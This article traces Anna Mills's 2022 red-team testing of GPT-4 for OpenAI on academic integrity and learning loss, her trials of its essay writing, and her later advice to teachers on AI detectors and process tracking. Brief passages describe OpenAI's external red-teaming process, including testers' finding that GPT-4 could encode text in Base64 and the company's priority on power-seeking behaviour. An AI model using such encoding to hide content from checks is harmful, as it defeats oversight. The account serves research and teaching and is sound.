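# Anna Mills's testing of GPT-4 for OpenAI and what she told teachers about it

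## How a writing teacher came to test GPT-4, and what OpenAI credited her with

Anna Mills teaches English in California's public two-year community colleges. In 2022 she tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI first trained to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then adjusted using human ratings of its answers. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, along with a long document about its risks in which it thanked Mills by name.

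Mills had taught writing for many years before she tested GPT-4. Her CV lists City College of San Francisco from August 2005 to June 2022, then the College of Marin from August 2022 and Cañada College from a year later. Her courses ranged from developmental reading and writing to argument and literature, and she taught the essay in stages, with outlines, drafts and comments from other students. She also produced *How Arguments Work*, a free online textbook that at least 63 colleges have used. She was lead writer for seven of its chapters and managed a team of 14 instructors who helped write, adapt and review the material.

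Mills's early work on AI included a reading list, *AI Text Generators and Teaching Writing* (Mills, 2022), which collected articles, questions for teachers and ideas for limiting harm. She put it on the Writing Across the Curriculum Clearinghouse, an open-access educational website. In the introduction she names two worries about students who use AI without saying so, academic integrity and learning loss. By learning loss she means what students fail to learn when a machine does the writing that should have taught them. Both worries recur in her work for OpenAI. She dates the list to September 2022, a month after the company first contacted her, so it can't have prompted that contact.

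### How OpenAI found her

In *ChatGPT Just Got Better. What Does That Mean for Our Writing Assignments?*, an essay for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Mills (2023) recalls that OpenAI officials contacted her in August 2022 because they had noticed her posts on the company's developer forum and on social media. The posts discussed what text generators might mean for the teaching of writing. Her CV gives the same reason and dates her social media work on AI in education from July 2022, which, if correct, means OpenAI contacted her within weeks of her starting it.

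Both accounts come from Mills, but they fit OpenAI's timetable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks released with the model, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and the company began recruiting outside experts that month.

The forum, on OpenAI's own website, is for people who build software on the company's models, but its members were also discussing student essays well before ChatGPT existed. In a thread titled *My Biggest 2022 Prediction*, one member expected GPT-3 to take over college campuses and hoped somebody would build a tool that made it easier to write essays with it. Another pointed out that undergraduates could now sign up and write essays on OpenAI's own test page, and doubted that the company would have approved such an app from an outside developer. A university lecturer had tried GPT-3 on scientific writing and found it useless, at least in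 engineering, though promising for correcting grammar. Nothing in the thread identifies Mills as a participant, and she doesn't quote her own posts in the essay or the CV, so it's unclear exactly what drew the company's attention.

Mills agreed to test how well GPT-4 could produce "credible academic prose". It was the first time she had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and the secrecy must have been awkward because her public role was to keep other teachers informed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In January 2023 she published two articles about it and joined a task force on writing and AI, as one of eleven representatives of the Modern Language Association and the Conference on College Composition and Communication, two professional organizations in her field. By then she had seen a stronger model than the one her colleagues were worrying about, and presumably could not discuss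 it with them until March.

On her CV, Mills gives her job title as "Learning Impacts Red Teaming Consultant". She writes that she analysed GPT-4's performance on typical college essay assignments under various styles of prompting and wrote a detailed report for OpenAI on academic integrity and learning loss. She also called for technical measures such as watermarking, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made. A student who hands in AI text as their own has usually broken an academic integrity rule, but learning loss can happen even where the teacher permits AI, because the student still skips the practice. Neither Mills nor OpenAI appears to have published the report, so this description of it relies on her CV.

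Mills gives inconsistent dates for her testing. Her CV lists the work as running from August to December 2022. In her essay of March 23, 2023, she describes herself as among those who tested the model "over the past six months", which would mean from late September until about the time of the release. The six months probably refer to the whole group's work, and the CV is probably the better guide to her own part in it. OpenAI went on changing the model and ran an internal test of the launch version as late as March 10, 2023. If Mills stopped in December, she did her work for OpenAI on versions that the public never used.

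### Her name in the system card

A system card describes a model's risks, how the developer tested them and what it did about them. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI compares an early version with minimal safety measures to the version it launched. The outside experts tested early versions, including some with safety measures still in development.

The company calls this work "red teaming", a term for a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by people who think like attackers. In its footnotes, it acknowledges using the term loosely, for anyone who looked for edge cases and failures, and says it kept the term partly because it had used it with the testers. Mills also distances herself from the term, describing the work as what the officials "referred to as" red teaming. A security specialist would probably call what she did capability testing, since asking a model for a college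 essay is not much like attacking it.

Education was one of 13 fields in which OpenAI sought testers, alongside others such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. The company says it chose fields mainly because earlier models had already shown risks in them or because users were becoming more interested in them. It also acknowledges that its selection of testers was biased. They tended to have substantial higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thinks its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Mills, a Californian teacher who posted on OpenAI's own forum, fits this pattern fairly well, although as a community college instructor she had less connection to the AI industry than many of the other testers.

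In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks its "expert adversarial testers and red teamers" for testing the models at early stages and for informing both its risk assessments and the card. It adds that taking part does not mean endorsing its release plans or policies. It then lists 41 people alphabetically, with Mills twenty-second, and doesn't give their employers or say who tested what. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentions more than 50 experts without explaining the difference; some testers may have preferred not to be named. The disclaimer protects the testers as well as the company, and Mills's inclusion is not evidence that she thought GPT-4 was ready for release.

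Murgia (2023), in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team*, gives some details that the acknowledgements leave out. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of the testers and printed a list of 14 with their jobs and interests. It lists Mills as an English instructor at the College of Marin, "testing for learning loss", which matches her CV. The article quotes several of the other testers but not Mills.

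Murgia also reports that the testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of the people interviewed were paid about $100 an hour, so a typical fee would have been between $1,000 and $4,000. Murgia gives no separate figure for Mills. AAC&U's *Anna Mills*, a biography on the website of an association of American colleges, describes her as "a consultant for OpenAI", which suggests but doesn't prove that she was paid.

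The description of a 2025 podcast goes further and calls her the only educational specialist OpenAI recruited. This may be true, but the public documents don't establish it. Mills is the only one of the 14 testers on the newspaper's list whose subject is learning. But Murgia writes that the people interviewed included "teachers", in the plural, and the acknowledgements list another 27 names without professions. OpenAI also left some testers unnamed.

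The results of her work are harder to trace. According to Murgia, the team examined GPT-4's potential for helping with plagiarism. If so, OpenAI did not publish the result in the card. The card lists twelve areas of risk that OpenAI explored, from hallucination (making things up) to weapons and economic effects, but not education. Neither the main text nor the appendix contains a finding on plagiarism, cheating or academic writing. The appendix is mostly rubrics for judging the model's answers, full versions of harmful exchanges, and a long transcript in which the model looks for chemicals to buy. OpenAI has revised the card since March 2023, and the current version mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator released later that year. Near the end, OpenAI refers interested readers to its separate work on education.

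Murgia tells how another tester, Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. In the card, OpenAI describes an unnamed tester who did much the same with a literature search and a supplier's catalogue, and includes the transcript. Readers can therefore make a good guess at what White contributed, but they have nothing comparable for Mills. One possible reason is that OpenAI relied heavily on training the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal would have been little use against the problem Mills was studying, because a request for an essay looks the same whether it comes from a student dodging an assignment or from anyone else.

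The passage closest to her subject is about overreliance, OpenAI's term for users trusting and depending on the model too much and so missing its mistakes. OpenAI warns there that growing dependence may hinder people from developing new skills, or even lead them to lose important skills they already have. That sounds a good deal like learning loss, and her report may have had some influence on it. But the passage mentions neither students nor writing assignments, and the one outside work it cites is a literature review from June 2022, before the testers were recruited. The remedies it offers are mostly advice to software developers, such as documenting a system's limits and reminding users to evaluate its output critically. These would do little about a student who knows the essay is mediocre and hands it in anyway.

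### OpenAI's later account of outside testing

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses outside testers and uses their work. OpenAI's staff generally begin by choosing which areas to prioritize, based on early test results, the new abilities they expect, past content policy problems and the system's likely uses. The outside testers can then narrow or widen those areas. The company decides which versions of the model they may use and gives them instructions, which it often leaves open-ended when the aim is to discover new risks.

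Testers usually record each finding in a set format that includes the prompt, the model's output, a category, a risk rating and notes explaining the rating. Staff then sort the examples by checking whether an existing policy covers each one and whether the output breaks it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. Some findings become the basis for automated tests that the company can rerun cheaply. For instance, testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which rewrites data as ordinary characters, and OpenAI built further evaluations around that ability.

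A report on learning loss would probably not fit easily into such a process. The harm lies in what the student doesn't do, and someone rating only the essay would find it harmless. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming should also gather insight into risks outside existing policy, but they don't say what became of any such findings on education.

They acknowledge that testers often have research interests or other stakes of their own, and that seeing a model before everybody else may give them an unfair advantage. Mills gained some standing this way when the *Chronicle* introduced her essay as advice from an educator who had tested GPT-4 before its release. She used the advantage largely to advise other teachers.

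Ahmad and colleagues recall that for GPT-4 OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. Their appendix gives a longer list of example areas that a testing effort might cover. Medicine and law each have an entry, with questions about overconfident answers and invented citations. Education has no entry, although OpenAI had named it alongside medicine and law when describing its search for GPT-4 testers. It comes up only in a question about bias, where "educational access" is one of the decisions that a model might make unfairly.

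## What Mills tried with GPT-4 and what it did

In her *Chronicle* essay, Mills describes five kinds of trial, most in a few sentences. She had grown used to GPT-3's flat prose, and she felt "amazement and dread" when she first compared it with GPT-4's. She thinks working under a nondisclosure agreement probably added to the thrill. She found GPT-4's writing more precise and articulate, "a bit less boring", and somewhat better at showing how ideas connected.

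### Two summaries of one article

For her main example, Mills asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to summarise "Today's Masculinity Is Stifling", an *Atlantic* article by a mother whose son wore dresses to school. GPT-3.5 mentioned the boy's wish to wear dresses and "the reactions he faced from classmates and parents". GPT-4 presented the story as the mother's own experience and wrote that her son "confidently wore dresses to school despite potential backlash".

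Mills considered both summaries accurate but preferred GPT-4's. She thought it gave more information because it conveyed the boy's self-assurance and correctly presented the article as being about his mother's reactions as well as his choices. She also liked its more varied words and sentence structures.

From these two sentences alone, the improvement looks fairly small. GPT-4's sentence is more fluent, but it omits who reacted to the boy, and "potential backlash" leaves unclear whether anyone did. GPT-3.5 included both facts, so a teacher marking for completeness might prefer its sentence.

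### Asking for a student's mistakes

With permission, Mills gave GPT-4 a short piece of student writing that contained errors and asked it to continue in the same style. Its continuation was grammatically flawless. She thought an attentive professor would probably notice the sudden change.

She then repeated the experiment and told GPT-4 to insert errors. It put a few glaring ones in its first paragraph, such as "she point out the mental health challenges faces by adolescents", and none in the rest. The mistakes in the student's own first paragraph were different and minor, such as a missing apostrophe. Mills also found GPT-4 poor at imitating variants of standard English.

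### Personal essays, supplied sources and worms

Mills tested GPT-4 on personal writing, which some teachers hoped would be harder to automate. She had it write a literacy narrative, an essay about how the writer learned to read or write, and found it "semi-credible, if clichéd". It also wrote a "pretty decent" reflection on a writing process that had never taken place. John Warner, another writing teacher, had recommended asking students for their own perspectives. Mills found that GPT-4 would make one up if she told it to write as a Latinx single mother and add some "vivid details". She hadn't seen it produce anything truly original, but she thought it could mimic the results of critical thinking. She doesn't quote any of these outputs in the essay, so readers have to rely on her descriptions.

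GPT-4 could not have completed other assignments without Mills's help. Its training data ended in September 2021, so on its own it had no information about later events. During the testing for OpenAI, Mills pasted in sources, current news or whatever else an assignment required. She could give it an article and ask for an analysis, and a user could split a reading across several prompts if it was too long for one.

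In slides for a presentation after the release, Mills adds bits of personal experience and descriptions of images to the list of things a user could supply. She concludes that the model can produce "something passable for most prompts with a little help", and asks teachers to tell her if they find a kind of prompt it can't do. The help needed is sometimes more than a little, because somebody has to find the sources, choose the extracts and, as she advises, keep prompting to refine the output. A student who does all this has done some of the assignment, though not the writing.

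In one example, Mills asked ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-4, to explain to an academic audience why people who eat worms are more likely to choose a life partner wisely. It wrote a short academic paper concluding that eating worms doesn't directly cause good decisions, and that the correlation exists because worm-eaters tend to be open-minded, adaptable and nonconformist. The paper sounds more respectable because it separates correlation from causation, as careful scholars do. But there was no correlation to explain, and the model had only repeated the false premise in Mills's question.

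Mills used the paper to show that a text can make "an utterly stupid point" in a confident academic style. The paper is weaker evidence that GPT-4 couldn't recognise the point as stupid, because she had asked for an explanation, not an opinion on whether the claim was true. A human ghostwriter with the same instructions might have written something similar.

### Her verdict, and how far the examples support it

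Mills's amazement and dread faded after a week or so. As she read more of GPT-4's output, she kept describing it as "underdeveloped" or "lacking specifics", and often found it simplistic and formulaic. Like the older models, it sometimes made up facts and sources, and it made mistakes in reasoning and analysis. She concluded that the model was better "but it was also the same", and that it "had not gained understanding".

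Readers can check at least some of the improvement by comparing the two summaries. The claim about understanding is harder to assess because Mills doesn't define the word and had only the model's output to judge by. In the essay she mostly warns teachers not to be overawed by fluent prose, and her examples support that warning however one defines understanding.

They are single examples, though, and she chose them herself. She gave no scores, had nobody grade the outputs blind, and knew which model had produced each one. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a second attempt at inserting errors might have gone better or worse. One example shows that GPT-4 could write a plausible reflection, but not how often it would succeed, and one failure is weak evidence that it couldn't do a task.

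Some of the examples come from outside the confidential tests. Mills ran the worm prompt in ChatGPT. She also links to transcripts on ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, so she probably ran or repeated several of the other trials on the public version.

Grades for GPT-4 come from another source, Slow Boring's 2023 newsletter article *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*. A student who had just finished her first year submitted GPT-4's work for a set of Harvard courses and reported three As, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a pass, for an average of 3.57 out of 4. The article originally included a C for Expository Writing, which lowered the average to 3.34. The editor removed it because the graduate student who supplied the prompt and the grade didn't teach that course. Seven grades aren't many, but they suggest that prose Mills found underdeveloped could still earn good grades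 at a selective university.

### Whether later models can copy a student

Because GPT-4's sentences were much more sophisticated than GPT-3.5's, Mills thought future versions would probably get better at copying an individual's "syntax and error patterns". Students might soon be able to give an AI program their past essays and get new drafts in their own style.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *StudentSim*. For 15 people learning English as a second language, they scored how well generated essays matched each learner's overall error rate and typical kinds of error, with higher scores meaning a closer match. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.472, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.514. But Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 0.513 with no special training, so GPT-5.4's general ability seems to have helped very little.

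Yang and colleagues then trained the small model on records from 200 learners, and then on each individual's own records. Its score rose to 0.562. An ordinary student would struggle to repeat this because it takes a large collection of other people's corrected essays as well as their own, and the typical learner in the source data had written only three essays.

Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*, ran a test much closer to Mills's error trial, but larger. They asked models to write essays at specified levels of ability and compared the results with real essays by American students in grades 7 to 10. The table gives their figures for weak writers. The last column is for a small model they trained on real student essays and their scores.

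| Measure | Real essays | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 |
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 |

Claude, Anthropic's model, got the rate of grammar errors about right, but it made capitalisation errors nearly twenty times as often as the students did, and its sentences had about half as many clauses. Do and colleagues call this "superficial corruption". The small model built more realistic sentences but made far too few mistakes. Mills had seen both problems in GPT-4, which wrote too cleanly when she asked it to continue and too crudely when she asked for errors. But a model could fail to match a level of ability and still match an individual's style.

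Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested style in general in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using product reviews by 100 Amazon customers chosen because each wrote very consistently. They gave six models three reviews by one customer, about 2,100 words, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They then used software that compares writing styles to judge whether the same person could have written the new review and the originals. Five of the models passed no more than 3% of the time.

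Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Gupta and Ishihara counted 743 sentences that it had copied word for word, and 690 even when the prompt forbade copying. They found only 58 such repeats between different reviews by the same customers. A teacher who had kept the student's earlier essays could catch such copying fairly easily. An earlier study, *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), also concluded that models struggle to pick up an everyday writer's style from a few samples.

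Mills seems to have been right that models would improve at this, but wrong that they would do so soon. The evidence is limited because Gupta and Ishihara tested models from about a year ago, on reviews rather than essays, and none of these studies tested imitation with the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

A poor imitation may also be good enough for a student's purposes. Gupta and Ishihara point out that text that fails a software comparison can still fool a human reader. It can also fool AI detectors. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on human writing, AI text from a very short prompt, and AI text that imitated a particular author. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the detectors caught the text from the short prompt almost every time but missed the imitations far more often.

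### Which weaknesses remain

"Simplistic" is no longer the obvious complaint about AI prose. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features that psychologists of language associate with difficult reading. Among other material, they compared 980 AI essays on school assignments with 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine of the leading or near-leading models studied used more rare word combinations than people do, and more sentences in which a thing performs an action that normally needs a person or an animal. The differences tended to be smaller in essays than in chat or coding, and they may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on 19 of 21 comparisons. These are measures of sentences, though, and Mills was complaining at least as much about thin ideas.

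Whether AI writing is thin on content now depends more on the model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had strong models identify which company's AI had written a text and explain how they could tell. According to these explanations, OpenAI's models hedge and stay generic where others give specifics, much like what Mills wrote about GPT-4 in 2023. Google's models rely on clichés, while opinion pieces by Anthropic's models are full of accurate detail. The judges were AI models themselves, but they had to support each observation with a quotation.

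Invented sources are still a problem. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini made up named sources and quotations in news articles, while OpenAI's models tended to flag gaps in their information. The models were given only a topic and a length, much like a student's prompt with no readings attached. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that many published papers contain a modest share of references that don't exist, and that the rate is higher in fields that appear to use more AI. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes the same risk in student dissertations, especially in the literature review, and cites a count of more than 4,000 fabricated references in studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. The studies' authors didn't check these references, some of which must have come from older models.

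The worm essay is the only example of faulty reasoning Mills gives. A benchmark called BullshitBench now tests models on that sort of prompt, measuring how often they clearly reject questions with nonsensical premises. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time. Claude models then began to push back in more than 70% of cases. Arena, which publishes the benchmark's results, lists 88 model configurations with rejection rates from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate, and Claude models hold the top 11 places. A teacher who wanted to repeat the worm demonstration would now have to choose the model carefully.

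## What Mills told teachers to conclude

Most of Mills's *Chronicle* essay is advice to other teachers. Put as an argument, it has four premises:

1. With a little help from the user, GPT-4 can produce passable work for most writing assignments.
2. Later models will do better, so a weakness that a teacher finds today probably won't last.
3. Detection software gives only a probability that AI wrote an essay.
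4. Writing assignments exist for what students learn by doing them, since nobody needs one more student essay.

Mills concludes that teachers should put their effort into making students want to write and supporting them while they do it.

Her tests for OpenAI support only the first premise. The second relies on computer scientists, who agreed that language models still had room to improve, and the third relies on published reports of detectors making mistakes. The fourth is an old principle among writing teachers.

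Even if all four are true, they show only that out-prompting and detection are unreliable, not that motivation works. They also leave out the option of having students write in class. Mills discusses this option in *Rethinking Writing for Assessment in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, her slides for an online UC San Diego symposium on April 18, 2023. She thinks in-class writing may work some of the time, but that it leaves too little time to develop ideas in a longer piece. It can also cause anxiety and create barriers for students with disabilities. Her own answer is to combine approaches, which she calls a "working hypothesis".

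The testing nevertheless gave her whole argument authority. The *Chronicle*'s subtitle identified her by it, and she mentioned it at the start of her slide on whether teachers can out-prompt ChatGPT. The next slide began "But don't take my word for it." She urged teachers to try their own assignments on GPT-4 and compare several models, and she offered to run a prompt from the audience live. GPT-4 was public by then, so her listeners could check the first premise themselves.

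### Assignments that AI can't do

Out-prompting means designing an assignment that AI is supposed to be unable to complete. In early 2023, teachers were suggesting assignments that required quotations or covered very local issues or events too recent for the model's training data. Mills called this a dead end, because in her tests she had pasted in whatever information the model lacked. She had previously recommended assignments about images and video, but now warned that they would deter students only briefly, because OpenAI had already published samples of GPT-4 analysing images. She was right, and chatbots now routinely analyse images and search the web.

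Mills's defence of personal narratives and reflections is more limited. She says teachers shouldn't expect these assignments to prevent AI use, but that students may care more about such writing and so be less inclined to have AI do it.

The idea of an AI-proof assignment is still around. Mingay (2026), in *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, suggests that teachers give up the illusion that they can spot AI text and devise assignments that AI can't help with. Mills's objection applies to anything students write at home, but it is much weaker for tasks they do under supervision.

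Mills mostly recommends what writing teachers already considered good practice. She suggests giving assignments that connect to real situations and leave students some choice, and explaining what students gain from struggling with the words. She also advises teachers to break the work into stages and comment on it along the way, because students who feel overwhelmed may turn to a text generator out of desperation. In the slides, she adds individual conferences, video feedback, and asking students to share and comment on the version history of their documents.

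All of this takes more time than grading a finished paper, and Mills asks colleges for smaller classes, teaching assistants and training. John Warner, a writing teacher and columnist, notes that a national association of English teachers recommends at most 45 writing students per instructor each term, but he never had fewer than 65 and sometimes had more than 150.

Mills offers no measurements of how much these methods reduce AI use, but her later experience suggests that they aren't enough alone. In November 2023 she reported that students had submitted unacknowledged AI work despite all these methods, and in July 2026 she said it still happened every semester. She has no comparison group, so the problem might have been much worse without the methods.

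### The disagreement with John Warner

Warner is the only writing teacher whose advice Mills disputes by name in the essay. She quotes him from December 2022: "If AI can replace what students do, why have students keep doing that?" He wanted teachers to change their grading so that fluent but dull prose no longer passed, and to ask students for synthesis and their own perspectives. Mills found this inspiring but replied that GPT-4 could already write passing responses to such prompts. She also argued that an assignment can be worth giving even if AI can do it.

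In reply, she first questions whether stricter grading would work. GPT-4's Harvard grades suggest that its prose could satisfy demanding readers, though those graders may not have used anything like Warner's standard.

Mills and Warner agree about out-prompting more than her essay suggests. In *ChatGPT Can't Kill Anything Worth Preserving*, Warner (2022) calls it a mistake to think that teachers can out-prompt AI. ChatGPT could do some of the assignments he tried from his own textbook, and he had little confidence that it would remain unable to do the others. He thought his teaching was safe because he graded the process as well as the product. He asked students how and why they had made their choices, collected the work that came before the final draft, and talked to them one-on-one. He credits this approach with a decade free of plagiarism cases, but that decade was before ChatGPT.

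They differ more over what it means when AI does an assignment well. Warner thinks it often shows that the assignment was poor. He gave ChatGPT a question from a sample Advanced Placement literature exam, which high school students take for college credit, and judged the answer would easily get the top score. He hopes courses built around such essays will end. He also used to ask new students whether they would accept an A for a course with no classes, no work and no learning. About 60 to 65% said yes the first time, and 85% six or seven years later. He saw this as a rational response to a system that rewards grades over learning.

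Mills worries that teachers will throw out useful exercises along with the bad ones. Summarising an article is one useful exercise. GPT-4 did it well in her tests, but a student doing it still has to read closely and decide what matters. Warner could probably accept this, because his real test is whether the work is worth doing. He and Mills still disagree about particular assignments, and about how much AI's success at them should count against them.

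Warner doesn't appear to have answered Mills directly. In *AI Can't Do Student Peer Review* (Warner, 2025), he describes himself as a sceptic and perhaps a "resister", but not someone who refuses AI altogether. Before using it for a task, he asks what matters about the human activity it would replace. He thinks the main benefit of students commenting on each other's drafts goes to the student giving the comments, who has to think about the same writing problem from another angle. A student who only receives comments from AI misses that benefit.

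Mills has helped develop an exercise called Peer & AI Review + Reflection, in which students get comments from classmates and from AI and then reflect on both. Students still have to respond to each other's work, which is the part Warner values most.

By November 2026, Warner had given well over a hundred talks and interviews on the subject and was fairly optimistic. In *What (if Anything) Do We Value About Teaching Writing?* (2026), he reports significant progress, especially where students, teachers and administrators work on the problem together. He thinks that framing the problem as cheating is unproductive and that people need to discuss their values first. As a sign of change, he mentions the many Princeton students who objected in the student newspaper to free ChatGPT subscriptions because they wanted to learn. But students who write to a newspaper about wanting to learn are probably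 not the ones submitting AI essays.

### Studying AI, and whether that requires using it

Mills advised teachers to start discussing AI with their classes without waiting to become experts. She argued that students who are trying to sound academic are especially likely to be fooled by a confident academic style, so teachers should show them examples of eloquent nonsense, such as GPT-4's paper on eating worms.

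She also wanted students to know about the "Eliza effect", the tendency to attribute human qualities to a computer even when one knows better. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist, felt deeply unsettled after talking to Microsoft's Bing Chat, and Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that one of the company's language models was sentient. Mills didn't claim to know how such conversations might affect students with depression or anxiety. She suggested explaining how the technology works, avoiding language that treats it as a person, and talking about the emotions it can produce.

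Her slides describe activities for putting this into practice. Students learn how language models predict text, read a newspaper article, and compare ChatGPT's critical assessment of the article with one by a human writer. They discuss what ChatGPT missed and how a student's essay might have turned out if it had started from ChatGPT's version. The teacher supplies the AI text, so students don't need an account. Mills doubted that students needed lessons in prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to a model, because the technical details would probably change before they graduated. She also asked whether criticising AI text was a better use of class time than criticising human writing.

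A Texas A&M University handout condenses the essay into short tips, including ones about the Eliza effect and not waiting to feel like an expert. Mills has also kept adding exercises. In Teaching in Higher Ed's podcast interview *Feedback, Voice, and AI in the Writing Classroom with Anna Mills* (July 2026), she describes a pilot in which AI gives a student two reasonable but incompatible sets of comments, and the student has to decide which one fits the purpose of the essay.

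In 2023 Mills told teachers that they could teach about text generators whether or not they taught with them. She seems to have taken a stronger position in a later interview with Lisa Sperber, a fellow writing teacher. Mills published extracts from the interview in *Open Practices for Wicked Problems*. Asked about the AI refusal movement, she argued that people need experience using AI if they want to understand it, answer back, and reduce its harms. She notes that she went on to qualify this claim.

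Mills's own testing is some evidence that people need to use AI to criticise it well. She learned how badly GPT-4 imitated a student's mistakes by asking it to try, and she could hardly have worked that out from OpenAI's announcements. However, the teachers who read her essay learned the same thing without prompting the model. Somebody has to use AI for the criticism to be good, but it doesn't follow that every teacher must.

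Critics of AI in education also dispute how useful that experience is. In *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a collection of opinion pieces from The Chronicle of Higher Education, one contributor rejects the message that students must master skills such as prompt engineering to be competitive. The contributor blames that message on technology companies desperate to recover their investments, and on the administrators and faculty who repeat their advertising. An essay published in spring 2026 by the AAUP, an association of American professors, argues that universities have overreacted to AI, as they have to many earlier fashions. A company's motives are a good reason to ask for evidence, though they don't prove its claims false. Mills had her own doubts about prompt engineering.

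She also concedes part of the ethical case for refusing. In a November 2023 interview, *AI Q&A* by Leon Furze, she said that companies had not created these systems ethically or legally, but that the systems existed and were useful. A teacher who agrees with her about how the systems were created might reasonably decline to become a customer. Students can opt out of the AI part of Mills's feedback exercise, and she says that some instructors who are very much against AI have still joined the project.

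### From opposing detectors to using one

In March 2023, Mills's main objection to AI detectors was that they sometimes labelled human writing as AI, which could lead to false accusations. She also questioned whether teachers had the legal right to give student work to the detector companies, and pointed out that small changes to AI text could defeat the detectors. According to the testing organisation ETS, OpenAI's detector correctly identified AI text only 26% of the time.

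Turnitin, whose software many colleges use to check for plagiarism, advertised that its AI detector caught 97% of AI writing and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human writing. In her April slides, Mills objected that the company had shared no data and hadn't tested the detector on ChatGPT running GPT-4. The day before the talk, she had given the US Bill of Rights to GPTZero, another detector, which labelled it "likely AI".

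Even if Turnitin's advertised rates were accurate, a teacher couldn't tell from them how much to trust a particular flag, because that also depends on how many of the essays AI wrote, which the teacher doesn't know. Suppose that AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays. The detector would correctly flag 97 of them and wrongly flag about nine of the other 900, so about one flag in 12 would be on an innocent student's essay. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, about one flag in three would be wrong.

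In November 2023 Mills still did not use an AI detector, but her students' unacknowledged use of AI had convinced her that they needed some accountability. She had them do more early writing in class and experimented with process tracking, which records how a student produces a document. The MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI, to which Mills belonged, explains in *What is process tracking and how is it used* (2024) that the software can log how long a student spent, what they typed or pasted, and how much they revised. Some programs can replay the whole process.

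Process tracking failed Mills in the fall of 2024. In *A brief update*, she describes a first-year student who kept submitting work that clearly wasn't his, though the document history showed him typing it. He may have copied it out by hand or used an autotyper, a program that imitates typing. A later guide, *AI Detection and Accountability*, states as fact that he used an autotyper, but Mills didn't know whether he had. He confessed when he realised that she wouldn't give him credit and that, if he appealed, the college would run his writing through a detector. The threat of detection worked in this case, but his confession isn't evidence that the detector was accurate.

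In February 2025 Mills announced that she had started using Turnitin's detector after two years of arguing against detectors. Besides the student's case, she cited research suggesting that detectors probably weren't biased against English learners, that teachers were worse at recognising AI text than they thought, and that some detectors were fairly accurate on text copied straight from a chatbot. The question of bias isn't settled, and Mills later told a reader that she knew of two main studies with opposite findings.

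In a 2025 reply to another reader, Mills said she wasn't running most student writing through a detector, but might ask for a Turnitin check if she had doubts. A year later, her syllabus required students to submit every major essay to Turnitin. She tells them she won't treat the result as proof. If Turnitin flags an essay, she looks at the student's record of the writing process and may ask for a meeting. Students who can discuss the work get the benefit of the doubt, and the others have to rewrite it.

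She also said in the Sperber interview that teachers already have suspicions, so it makes sense to get some help from software, as long as they remember that it is imperfect. This is a fair point against teachers who trust their own instincts, because those instincts produce false positives too. But it assumes that teachers can treat a score as a weak hint, which some may find difficult once they have seen the score.

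Several colleagues disagreed with her. Krause (2025), in *I'm Still Not Using AI Detection Software; However…*, sympathised but relied on version histories and on knowing the writing of about 25 students per class. All the students he met with over suspicious work more or less confessed, but he can learn little from this about any AI work that never made him suspicious. Potkalitsky, in *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, objected to the other half of her approach, arguing that tracking substitutes observable behaviour for learning and presents students to their colleges as "risk profiles".

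One reader argued that detectors reverse the burden of proof, so students constantly have to prove their innocence. Mills answered that she doesn't report anyone to an academic integrity office and would hold the same meeting with a student if her suspicion came from intuition. The reader replied that a teacher who gives the grade is still judge and jury, and should ask every student to explain their work, whatever the detector's result. This would be fairer, but Mills had said in another exchange that she didn't have time to meet each student about every essay. Instead, she asks all of them for a short video about their writing process.

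Her doubts returned in the fall of 2025, when Turnitin flagged significantly more of her students' essays. She met with many of the students and often ended up apologising. She suspects that a change to the software was causing more false positives, but she can't be sure that every student who persuaded her was telling the truth. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The Question of AI Detection* quotes Bassett and colleagues (2026), who say that in real use nobody can distinguish a false positive from a genuine case. It also mentions that universities accused about 6,000 Australian students, many of them wrongly, on the basis of detection tools.

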